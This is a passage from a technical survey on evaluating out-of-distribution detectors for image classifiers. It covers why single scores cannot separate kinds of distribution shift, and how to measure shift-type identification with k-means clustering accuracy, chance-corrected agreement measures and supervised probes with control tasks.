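Jaziri and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against single scores, extending a result from *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021). Zhang and colleagues set out to explain why generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. As a result, a detector that flagged low densities did worse than chance.

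Let P be the ID distribution and φ(x) any statistic computed from a single input x. Suppose that, with positive probability, an input x drawn from P cannot be identified from φ(x), even if P is known. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that there is then another distribution, Q, under which φ has exactly the same distribution as under P. Any test based only on φ therefore flags inputs from Q and P at the same rate, and its AUROC is 0.5.

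Their illustration uses a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, with the log-density as φ. The log-density depends only on distance from the origin, so moving every point onto the diagonal while keeping its distance turns the cloud into a line without changing the log-densities. Reflecting points until they all lie in two opposite quadrants also leaves the log-densities unchanged.

Jaziri and colleagues' proposition has the same condition and states that there are two distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, which differ from P and from each other although φ has the same distribution under all three. The proof constructs them as follows:

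1. Split a level set into two parts, A and B, that both have positive probability under P.
2. For Q₁, multiply the probability of A by a constant λ between 0 and 1, leave B alone, and rescale both so that the level set keeps its original total.
3. For Q₂, do the same but reduce B instead of A.
4. Repeat this for the other level sets that can be split, and leave the rest unchanged.

The total probability of each level set of φ stays the same, so the distribution of φ does not change. Within the level sets, Q₁ gives more weight to B and Q₂ gives more weight to A, so Q₁ and Q₂ differ.

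Four points are enough to show it. Let P give each point a probability of 0.25, let a and b have a score of 0 and c and d a score of 1, and set λ to 1/4:

| Point | Score | P | Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| b | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| c | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| d | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

For Q₁, the probability of point a first falls to 0.0625. Rescaling the probabilities of a and b to their original total of 0.5 then gives 0.10 and 0.40. The score is 0 half the time under all three distributions, so guessing between Q₁ and Q₂ from the score is right only half the time. Someone who sees the point itself can guess Q₁ for b and d and Q₂ for a and c, and will be right 80% of the time.

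The extension is small because Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath already refer to a set of alternatives, their two-dimensional illustration contains two, and varying λ in their proof produces infinitely many.

### What the proposition leaves open

In the proposition, Q₁ and Q₂ have the same scores as the ID data, so a detector misses them altogether, whereas the real families in the histograms are often detected but overlap with each other. The same construction covers that case if it starts from an OOD distribution instead of P. Suppose the four points in the table are all OOD and every ID input scores below 0. Then Q₁ and Q₂ both have an AUROC of 1, but the score still cannot separate them from each other.

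A more serious limitation is that the proof shows only that some indistinguishable distributions exist. The artificial ones it constructs give positive probability to exactly the same inputs as P, so if P is a distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, Q₁ and Q₂ contain the same photographs in different proportions. Neither contains handwritten digits or cars with a black rectangle over them, unless P does. The proposition therefore can't establish whether digits and butterflies have similar scores, which depends on the particular data and detector.

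Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame estimation error for the failures on natural images. They think it is reasonable to assume, though impossible to test, that an image of a house number has zero probability under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. A perfect density model would then separate the two sets completely, but a very small error can ruin the detector. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model moves 1% of the probability evenly onto 10,000 OOD images. Each OOD image is then slightly more probable than each ID image, although the average log-likelihood of ID images has fallen by only 0.01.

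In one experiment, a generative model trained on pictures of clothing had an AUROC of 0.10 against handwritten digits. Training it to assign low probability to digits raised the AUROC to 1.00 and barely changed the likelihood it assigned to clothing. This worked because the researchers knew which OOD data to train against. Their main recommendation is that anyone comparing detectors should first specify which out-distributions matter.

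The proof also works when φ is a vector, with a level set containing all the inputs that share the same vector. The proposition therefore applies to DISC's own statistics wherever they give different ID images the same values. It does not constrain every single-number statistic, however. Writing the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image one after another produces one very long number that identifies the image exactly. This number discards no information, although a threshold on it would be useless. A statistic is limited by the information it discards, and its number of components is only a rough guide to that.

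The case for statistic vectors therefore has to rest on experiments. Adding a statistic can't lower the best possible type accuracy, because a rule can leave it out, but it may not help. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) has an example where it does. A model that grades severity makes two errors on grade 3 cases with nearly the same overall uncertainty, 0.024 and 0.027. The model predicts grade 0 for one case, a dangerous miss, and grade 2 for the other. Splitting the uncertainty into a contribution from each class gives clearly different patterns for the two errors.

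Balachandran's results are less encouraging. The detector in that study computes 77 numbers that describe how a network's features respond when parts of its attention mechanism are switched off. A linear classifier trained on these numbers with labelled ID and OOD examples separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. A detector fitted to the same numbers using only ID data did worse than a plain Mahalanobis distance on the network's features in ten of twelve settings. The 77 numbers therefore contained enough information to separate ID from OOD, but finding the useful direction required labels. The tests did not measure whether the numbers could also identify the family of shift.

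### Whether a classifier's outputs address the right question

Most of the detectors compared so far take their statistics from a classifier trained only on ID classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a mistake in principle. A classifier learns what separates its own classes, but its training does not require it to learn what separates them from everything else. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, and logit-based detectors measure whether the classifier is uncertain about the label. Li and colleagues hold that neither measurement tests whether the input came from another distribution.

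One of their experiments shows the problem with features. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54.

A detector may fail to use the right information even when the features contain it. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used OOD data to select the directions in feature space most useful to the Mahalanobis distance, which raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for one set of new classes made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of wild species. This is discouraging for a general-purpose detector but more hopeful for identifying the family of shift, because families that stand out in different directions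 may be separable from the full features even when a single distance gives them similar scores.

To estimate how much information the features lack, the team trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features and called its remaining error irreducible. The word "irreducible" is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might make fewer errors on the same features.

Logit-based scores have a different problem with ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. The classifier rightly has low confidence in the label for these photographs, although they are ID, and the scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the classifier was about as confident on pictures of striped textures, which are OOD, as on ID images, and detection was close to chance.

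Li and colleagues extend the criticism to generative models, which estimate the density of ID inputs, p(x). Deciding whether x is OOD requires comparing that density with p(x | OOD). In their example, ID data come from N(0, 1) and OOD data from N(2, 1). The true ID density is the same at −2 and 2, although OOD inputs are rarely near −2. Using it as a score gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the ID mean far to the left ranks inputs by x itself, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible here.

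Identifying the family of shift requires even more information. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an OOD input x belongs to family i is proportional to the family's share of the inputs times p(x | family i). ID data alone don't determine either quantity, however good the model of p(x) is.

### Replies and remedies

The argument shows that classifier-based detection is not guaranteed to work, but it can still work fairly well on many benchmarks. For example, features that separate cats from trucks often take unusual values on a handwritten digit. Some poor results are also due to errors in the benchmark. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.33 on a benchmark of scanned documents, then found that the training data included memos, the supposedly new class. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 0.91. Balachandran regards the two findings as complementary, because correcting the benchmark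 still left a gap between detectors fitted to ID data and classifiers trained with OOD labels.

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend the ratio of OOD to ID densities as a principled score. The ratio meets the objection to using p(x) alone, but it requires choosing a stand-in for the OOD distribution. If the stand-in is uniform, the ratio again ranks inputs by p(x) alone.

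Another proposed remedy uses only epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited training data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, while OOD inputs remain just as OOD. In their experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse with more ID data and approached the performance of an ordinary network. The approach can still help when training data is limited. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores beat their ordinary counterparts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images or fewer.

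Uncertainty researchers have responded to the criticism in different ways. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) accepts it and rejects OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty, though it reports the results for interested readers. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) mentions the criticism but runs the test alongside other measures. *probly* (2026), a software library, still includes OOD detection as a standard task.

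Whether a classifier's uncertainty is the wrong quantity also depends on what the detector is for. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) agrees that pure OOD detection depends only on the two input densities, but adds that the best score changes if the system must also avoid misclassifying ID inputs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that different scores suited these two tasks on recordings of brain activity. A generative score detected OOD recordings well but gave little indication of which ID recordings the classifier would get wrong. Maximum softmax probability was unsuitable for OOD detection but tracked accuracy on ID recordings, except at its very highest values.

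Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that copes with mild covariate shifts to a detector that flags them. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* takes nearly the opposite position, that detectors are most valuable for catching subtle covariate shifts that make a network less accurate. Using detectors this way cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40% in its case study on outlining polyps in medical images.

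The most direct remedy is to add a class for OOD inputs to the classifier and train it on examples of them. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the OOD class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD because they resemble cups, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A classifier trained to distinguish several OOD families has the same problem with inputs from a family it has never seen.

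## Clustering accuracy: separating types without labels

A classifier that names OOD families needs labelled examples of each one, while clustering groups inputs whose scores or statistic vectors are close together, without using labels. Labels are needed only afterwards, to measure clustering accuracy, which is the share of inputs whose group matches their OOD family. Jaziri and colleagues report this accuracy for every detector in their comparison.

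### From detector output to clusters

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the detector on every OOD input and record its score or statistic vector, vᵢ.
2. Rescale the statistics so that none dominates merely because of its units. The usual way is z-scoring, which subtracts each statistic's mean and divides by its standard deviation.
3. Run k-means with k equal to the number of families.
4. Pair each cluster with one family so that clusters and families agree as often as possible.
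5. Count the share of inputs whose cluster is paired with their own family.

K-means looks for k centres, m₁ to mₖ, that minimise

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖vᵢ − mⱼ‖²,

the sum of squared distances from each input to its nearest centre. With two or more statistics this problem is NP-hard, as Grønlund, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D*, explain, so programs usually settle for Lloyd's algorithm. It starts from arbitrary centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its inputs, and repeats until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the sum, but the algorithm may stop at a poor solution, for example with two centres inside one group and a single centre stretched over two others.

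The result of k-means depends on the starting centres. A common variant, k-means++, spreads them out. Running the algorithm from many random starts and keeping the run with the smallest sum of squares also helps. Keeping the run with the highest accuracy would be cheating, because the labels would then help to choose the clusters.

### Matching clusters to families

K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 1 has no built-in connection to any family. Let N(j, f) be the number of inputs from family f in cluster j, and let π be a one-to-one matching that pairs cluster j with family π(j). With n inputs in total,

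clustering accuracy = (1/n) max_π Σⱼ N(j, π(j)).

Suppose three families have 100 inputs each and k-means divides them like this:

| | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Cluster 2 | 15 | 60 | 30 |
| Cluster 3 | 5 | 30 | 40 |

The six possible matchings give 180, 140, 95, 75, 65 and 45 correctly assigned inputs. The best one pairs cluster 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C, so the accuracy is 180/300, or 0.60.

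Five families have 120 possible matchings, and ten have more than 3.6 million. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, in time that grows with k³. Taking the largest remaining cell at each step can give a worse matching. *Normalised Clustering Accuracy* (Gagolewski, 2022) gives a table with rows (50, 25, 25), (21, 40, 39) and (39, 39, 22), for which this shortcut gets 112 inputs right and the best matching gets 128.

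The matching step uses every true label. This is fair for k-means, whose cluster numbers are arbitrary, but not for a system whose outputs already have fixed meanings. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recognise known classes and also group images of new ones. In its example, one output stands for a known class and another for a new class, and the two outputs are right for only 12 images. The Hungarian algorithm swaps their meanings because 90 answers then count as correct. On one fine-grained dataset, such reassignments inflated accuracy on new classes by 25.63 points. An OOD benchmark would have the same problem if it let the matching reassign a system's dedicated "ID" output.

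### Why accuracy cannot fall below 1/k

The average accuracy over all k! matchings is exactly 1/k. An input in cluster j from family f is correct in the (k − 1)! matchings that pair j with f, because the other k − 1 clusters can pair with the remaining families in (k − 1)! ways. The n inputs therefore give a total of n(k − 1)! correct assignments across all matchings, or n/k per matching on average. In the example, the six totals add up to 600 and average 100, a third of the 300 inputs.

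Clustering accuracy is never below 1/k, however bad the clusters are and however unequal the families, because the best matching is at least as good as the average one. This guarantee requires choosing and scoring the matching on the same inputs. If a researcher chooses the matching on one half of the data and scores it on the other, accuracy can fall below 1/k, because the matching is only guaranteed to be the best for the first half.

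The floor gives a quick check on published results. For example, five detectors in the ImageNet results of Jaziri and colleagues have accuracies below 0.20. The caption names five families, which makes the floor 0.20, so those figures cannot come from this procedure with k = 5.

### What noise scores

A random clustering usually scores above the floor, because the matching step picks the luckiest of k! pairings. In the extreme case of five inputs, one from each family, k-means with k = 5 gives each input its own cluster and the accuracy is 1.00 whatever the detector measured. The advantage shrinks as the sample grows. If the clusters have nothing to do with the families, the average accuracy is roughly as follows:

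| Inputs per family | Two families (floor 0.50) | Three families (floor 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

Gagolewski estimates such averages by simulation and leaves a general formula to future work. A permutation test measures the average for the data at hand:

1. Keep the clusters as they are and shuffle the family labels among the inputs.
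2. Find the best matching for the shuffled labels and record its accuracy.
3. Repeat this many times, say 999.

The mean of the shuffled accuracies estimates the accuracy expected by chance. The p-value is (1 + b)/1,000, where b is the number of shuffles with accuracy at least as high as that of the real labels. K-means does not need to be rerun for each shuffle because it does not use the labels.

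In the worked example, the shuffled accuracies average about 0.37, and fewer than 1% exceed 0.42. The observed 0.60 therefore gets a p-value of 0.001, the smallest possible with 999 shuffles. A small p-value shows only that clusters and families are related. With 1,000 inputs per family, an accuracy of 0.38 would get the same p-value but would be nearly useless for naming families.

Accuracy can be corrected for a baseline b with the formula (accuracy − b)/(1 − b), which still gives a perfect clustering a score of 1. An accuracy of 0.60 becomes 0.40 if the baseline is the floor, as in Gagolewski's normalised measure, and about 0.37 if it is the shuffled mean. Shuffling keeps the cluster sizes fixed, which is an assumption about what "random" means. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) describes two alternatives, drawing at random from all clusterings with the same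 number of clusters or from all possible clusterings, and each gives a different correction.

### Scaling, shape and size

Clustering accuracy measures whether the families form compact groups of similar size under the chosen scaling. The same information can therefore score well or badly depending on how the statistics encode it.

In a small example, two butterflies and two digits each have a reconstruction error and a texture measure. The butterflies have the values (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the digits have (0, 1) and (10, 1). Texture separates the families perfectly, but k-means with k = 2 splits the inputs by error, because that split has a within-cluster sum of squares of 1, compared with 100 for a split by texture. Each cluster then has one butterfly and one digit, and the accuracy is 0.50, the lowest possible value. Expressing texture in units a hundred times smaller raises the sum for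 the error split to 10,000 and leaves the sum for the texture split at 100, so k-means splits by texture and the accuracy is 1.00. Z-scoring gives both statistics the same spread, so the two splits tie.

The same thing happens with real data. *A nonparametric model for quality control of database search results* uses k-means to sort protein identifications by two features. One has a typical value of 2.5 and can exceed 10, while the other lies between 0 and 1. Only the first feature affected the clusters when the values were raw, but both did after z-scoring. In *The impact of neglecting feature scaling in k-means clustering*, Wongoutong (2024) compared five scaling methods and found that scaling improved accuracy when features had different units and made little difference when they had the same units. A vector that mixes pixel errors, similarity indices and divergences has features with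 different units.

Even after z-scoring, the choice of statistics gives some image properties more weight than others. Ten nearly identical texture measures contribute about ten times as much to the squared distance as one does. The data used to compute the mean and standard deviation also matter. A statistic that hardly varies on ID images but varies widely on OOD images will dominate the distance if it is scaled using ID data alone, but will count like any other if it is scaled using the OOD pool.

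The four inputs also show why k-means has trouble with elongated groups. Each family is a long, thin strip, and k-means cuts across both strips because that produces more compact clusters. Z-scoring does not help with strips that run diagonally, or with families that stretch in different directions.

K-means also tends to produce clusters of similar size, which is known as the uniform effect. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, credits the observation to Xiong and colleagues (2006) and describes how the centre of a small group moves into the region of a large one. In *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness* (2021), k-means reached an accuracy of only 0.73 on three visibly separate groups of 2,000, 500 and 500 points, compared with the 0.67 it would have scored by putting all 3,000 points into one cluster.

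Unequal sizes also let the largest family dominate the accuracy, because every input counts equally. To give each family the same weight, Gagolewski averages the families' shares of correctly clustered inputs and chooses the matching that maximises this average. The shares are worth reporting in any case, because the overall accuracy does not show how much they differ. In the worked example, the overall accuracy is 0.60, while the shares are 0.80 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.40 for C.

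### One score can only be cut into intervals

When the detector outputs a single score, each cluster is an interval on the number line, and the boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring centres. The optimal clusters are much easier to compute for single scores than for vectors. Grønlund and colleagues review algorithms that find them exactly, in time proportional to k times n once the scores are sorted. With these algorithms, the results for single scores do not depend on random starts, although the results for vectors still do.

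Intervals can fit the families poorly even when the score is enough to tell them apart. Suppose half of family A scores near −4 and half near 4, while family B scores near 0. A rule with two thresholds would separate them almost perfectly. K-means with k = 2 can make only one cut, so it puts half of A in the same cluster as B, for an accuracy of about 0.75.

K-means can also make cuts that don't correspond to any difference between types. In the earlier example, where A and B both follow N(2, 1) and C follows N(5, 1), the best possible type accuracy was 0.62. With three clusters and a large sample, k-means cuts at about 2.1 and 4.1 and reaches 0.60. The first cut splits both A and B roughly in half, and the matching credits one side to A and the other to B. The accuracy is close to the limit even though the score cannot distinguish A from B.

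Shifting a score or multiplying it by a constant does not change the clusters, but a nonlinear transformation can. Suppose one family scores 1 and 2 and another scores 20 and 100. On the raw scores, k-means with k = 2 puts 100 in its own cluster, giving an accuracy of 0.75. On their logarithms, it separates the families perfectly. The detector's AUROC stays the same because taking logarithms preserves the order of the scores. Two papers can therefore report the same AUROC for a detector but different clustering accuracies because only one of them used logarithms.

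### Other measures of agreement

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) uses pairs of inputs, so it doesn't require matching clusters to families. The original Rand index is the share of pairs that the clusters and families both put together or both keep apart. Most pairs belong to different families and usually land in different clusters, so almost any reasonable clustering scores high. The ARI subtracts the score expected if the cluster labels were shuffled at random, then rescales the result so that unrelated clusters score 0 on average and a perfect clustering scores 1.

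Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies the same correction to mutual information, which measures how much knowing an input's cluster reduces uncertainty about its family. In the worked example, the Rand index is 0.65, the ARI is 0.21 and the AMI is 0.19, none of which is comparable with an accuracy of 0.60.

The measures can also rank clusterings differently. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, compare two ways of clustering three families of 50:

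| | Cluster rows | Accuracy | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clustering | (50, 0, 0), (0, 44, 6), (0, 6, 44) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Second clustering | (48, 1, 1), (1, 46, 3), (1, 3, 46) | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

AMI scores the first clustering higher because one of its clusters is completely pure, while accuracy and ARI score the second higher. Romano and colleagues recommend ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when sizes are unequal and some groups are small. By that advice, ARI suits a balanced OOD benchmark, and AMI suits a log of real incidents with thousands of blurred images and a few dozen from a new class.

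Normalised mutual information (NMI) is also popular but lacks the correction for chance. When Romano and colleagues generated random clusterings of 100 objects with between two and ten clusters, those with ten tended to have the highest NMI with the true grouping. In *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, Fränti (2026) shows a k-means result with an NMI of 0.96 even though 18 of its 100 clusters were in the wrong place. In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) found that NMI's bias can change which algorithm appears best.

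All these measures evaluate existing clusters, whereas replacing k-means with a Gaussian mixture changes the clusters. The mixture model estimates a mean, a covariance matrix and a relative size for each cluster, so it can fit groups that are elongated or unequal in size. In Gagolewski's comparison of ten algorithms on 64 benchmark datasets, Gaussian mixtures had a median normalised accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for k-means.

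The extra flexibility of a Gaussian mixture requires more data. A covariance matrix for 100 statistics has 5,050 separate entries, and the model needs one matrix per cluster. This may be why the mixture beat k-means on each of the four individual metrics that Jaziri and colleagues tested but did slightly worse on the full DISC vector. If a detector's clustering accuracy rises sharply under a Gaussian mixture, the families were probably already separate but had shapes that k-means handles badly.

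### Choosing k

Setting k to the number of shift families gives the clustering algorithm information that a deployed system lacks, since nobody monitoring a stream of flagged images knows in advance how many kinds of shift it contains.

A wrong k limits accuracy even when the detector separates the families perfectly. With five equal families and k = 4, one family has no cluster to match, so accuracy cannot exceed 0.80. With k = 6, k-means might split one family in half. Only one half can match the family, so accuracy would be 0.90 even though every cluster is pure. ARI and AMI work with any number of clusters, but they also penalise such splits.

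Research on generalised category discovery has had to deal with this problem. A model in this field receives labelled images of some classes and an unlabelled pool that mixes those classes with new ones, and it has to recognise the old classes and group the new. Most methods take the number of new classes as given, which *ProtoGCD* (2025) calls unrealistic. Researchers have tried several ways of estimating it:

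- Vaze and colleagues, whose method *ProtoGCD* describes, run k-means on the labelled and unlabelled images together for many values of k. They keep the value that gives the highest clustering accuracy on the labelled images.
- *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) uses the silhouette score, which needs no labels. For each input, let a be the mean distance to the other members of its cluster and b the mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The input's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the chosen k has the highest average.
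- *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) estimates k every five epochs during an initial training phase of 30 epochs and keeps the largest estimate. Its experiments had shown that too small a k badly hurts accuracy on new classes, while too large a k does less harm.
- *Category Discovery* (2025), a survey, tests a method that asks people whether pairs of images show the same class. It needed answers for only 0.1% of the possible labelled pairs on fine-grained datasets and 0.01% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

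Errors in estimating k lowered overall accuracy by about 5.7 points on average in the *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* experiment. Unequal class sizes make k harder to estimate. Zhao and Han (2025), in *Generalized Category Discovery under the Long-Tailed Distribution*, use density-based clustering for data in which a few classes have most of the images.

These methods only partly carry over to OOD families. The approach of Vaze and colleagues needs labelled groups. A detector's developers have labels for the ID classes, but the k that best separates birds from ships may not be the k that best separates blur from new classes. Choosing k by silhouette score needs no labels, but it finds the number of compact groups in the detector's output, and these groups may not correspond to the benchmark's families. Handwritten digits could form ten groups, one per numeral, while mirrored and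 adversarial photographs could form a single group. A benchmark can show how much knowing k helps by reporting the accuracy at the true k alongside the ARI at an estimated k.

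## Supervised accuracy: training a probe to name the shift

K-means groups inputs by distance, so it can miss families that differ in only a few of a detector's numbers, or in how those numbers combine. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled examples, can find such differences. Its supervised accuracy is the share of held-out inputs whose OOD family it predicts correctly.

### Training and testing a probe

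The procedure has six steps:

1. Label each OOD input with its family.
2. Divide the inputs into training, validation and test sets.
3. Run the detector on every input and z-score the output, using the means and standard deviations of the training set.
4. Train the probe to predict the family from the detector's output v. The detector itself stays fixed.
5. Use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate and the stopping point.
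6. Measure accuracy on the test set.

The simplest probe is linear, softmax(Av + b). It computes one weighted sum of the statistics for each family and picks the family with the largest sum. Jaziri and colleagues instead use a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units and ReLU activations, max(u, 0), trained with 20% dropout.

With five families and a single score as input, the linear probe has 10 trainable parameters and the network has 67,589. With 100 statistics as input, the counts rise to 505 and 92,933. On a single score, the linear probe learns from the labels where to place its cuts, but it can give each family only one interval. The network can give a family several intervals, so it can handle the earlier case in which family A scores near −4 or 4 and family B scores near 0.

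Jaziri and colleagues trained their probe on "held-out in-distribution and OOD samples", which doesn't make clear whether in-distribution was one of the classes. Adding an in-distribution class of the same size as each of the five families would lower chance accuracy from 0.20 to 0.17.

### What the accuracy measures

The overlap between families sets the best type accuracy, which no probe can exceed on average. A probe's accuracy is therefore a lower bound on this limit, and a different probe or more training data might give a higher value. A low accuracy is weak evidence that the information is missing, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its summary of research on probes. The measured accuracy also has sampling error, with a standard error of about 0.02 for 500 independent test images and a true accuracy of 0.70.

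A second lower bound uses the probe's probabilities. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that

I(T; v) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy,

where T is the label, H(T) is its entropy and I(T; v) is the information that v carries about it. The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p over held-out inputs, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Five equally common families have an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the cross-entropy is 1.30 bits, the detector's output carries at least 1.02 bits about the family.

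The two bounds can disagree because accuracy depends only on the probe's top choice, while cross-entropy also penalises badly calibrated probabilities. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), one probe chose the right answer to four-option visual questions 66% of the time, about 41 points above chance. Its cross-entropy was 1.307, slightly above the label entropy of 1.267, so the second bound did not guarantee any information.

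High probe accuracy does not establish that the detector uses the information. A detector that flags inputs by reconstruction error alone does not use texture statistics, even if a probe can identify the shift family from them. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes two studies of this problem in language models. Ravichander and colleagues found that probes can accurately predict properties that a model does not need for its task. Elazar and colleagues removed information from a model to test whether its behaviour depended on that information. The same test would work on a detector, by removing what the probe relies on and checking whether the flags change.

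A probe also can't name a family that was missing from its training data. If it was trained only on mirrored, attacked and occluded photographs, it will give a butterfly one of those three labels. Detection can generalise further, because a new kind of input can still be labelled "abnormal". In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes trained on four types of error in reasoning traces also flagged the fifth type as an error.

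### When clustering and probing disagree

Suppose a detector outputs two statistics. Half of family A lies near (0, 0) and half near (1, 1), while half of family B lies near (0, 1) and half near (1, 0). Each corner has a tight cluster of 100 images.

The best solution for k-means with k = 2 puts the two left corners in one cluster and the two right corners in the other (or splits top from bottom). Either way, each cluster has equal numbers from A and B, so the accuracy is 0.50. Treating each cloud as a single point, the sum of squares is 1, compared with 2 for the correct split along the diagonals. K-means can also get stuck with three corners in one cluster and the fourth alone. That solution has a worse sum of squares (1.33) but a better accuracy (0.75).

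A linear probe trained with cross-entropy also performs at chance. Any weight that improves the fit at one corner worsens it as much at another, so the best fit has weights of zero and gives both families a probability of 0.50 everywhere. A line chosen to minimise the number of errors could separate one corner from the rest and classify three of the four correctly, which is the most any line can do.

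A network with two hidden units is enough to solve it. Let h₁ = max(x + y, 0) and h₂ = max(x + y − 1, 0). Then h₁ − 2h₂ is 0 at both A corners and 1 at both B corners, so a threshold of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 1.00. If the detector had output |x − y| instead of x and y, k-means and a linear probe would also have been perfect.

Clustering can fail for a simpler reason. In the earlier example with two butterflies and two digits, reconstruction error dominated the distances and k-means scored 0.50. A linear probe separates those families by texture alone. Using both kinds of probe therefore helps to explain a gap:

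| K-means | Linear probe | Network probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | The families form compact, separate groups. |
| low | high | high | The families differ in a direction that contributes little to the distances. |
| low | low | high | The difference lies in a combination of statistics, as with the four corners. |
| low | low | low | The output has little information about the family, or the probes need more data. |

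When Jaziri and colleagues joined the scores of their baseline detectors into one vector for CIFAR-10, k-means reached 0.49 and the network probe 0.71. They report no linear probe, so the gap could belong in the second row or the third. Clustering could also score higher than a probe, because its clusters are matched to labels on the same inputs used for scoring, while a probe has to predict new ones.

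### Control tasks

A flexible probe may do well by memorising individual items. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this using ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a vector. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from its vector. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the real and control accuracies selectivity:

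| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gains only 0.1 points on the real task but is far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to regularise a probe, did not reliably help. When Hewitt and Liang added it to a probe with two hidden layers, selectivity fell from 4.2 to 3.4. The dropout in the probe of Jaziri and colleagues therefore offers little protection against memorisation.

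The control works because the same words occur in both training and test sentences. Some later descriptions, such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), say only that inputs get random labels. If every image gets its own random label and the test images are new, even the most powerful probe scores at chance. That version can reveal a pipeline mistake but does not measure memorisation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences, and its control probes stayed at the baseline.

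An original photograph that appears in several altered versions is the counterpart, for OOD families, of a recurring word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for grouped data that suit this case. Its probes predict success from a language model's hidden states, and success rates differ between positions in the text. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can't beat it just by recognising the position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

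Applied to shift, the first control gives all versions of a photograph the same random family name and deliberately puts some versions in the training set and others in the test set. The probe's accuracy then measures how easily it recognises individual photographs. The second control shuffles the names "flip", "FGSM" and "occlusion" among the versions of each photograph. It should leave out butterflies and digits, because each of those images has only one version and there is nothing to shuffle.

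Control accuracy depends on the detector's output as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialised language model replaced the trained one. A long statistic vector identifies individual photographs better than a single score, so it may have lower selectivity even if it also identifies families better. Both accuracies are therefore worth reporting alongside their difference.

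As well as a random-label baseline, *Excess Separability* requires a comparison with the strongest classifier built on surface differences between the sets. For digits and photographs, colour saturation alone would be a strong baseline. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, compared a probe with random directions in a language model's internal states. When the task was to separate 108 text claims from 62 others, 95% of the random directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 at the last layer. A high AUROC on a small, structured test set may therefore be no better than a random direction could achieve.

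### Simple or powerful probes

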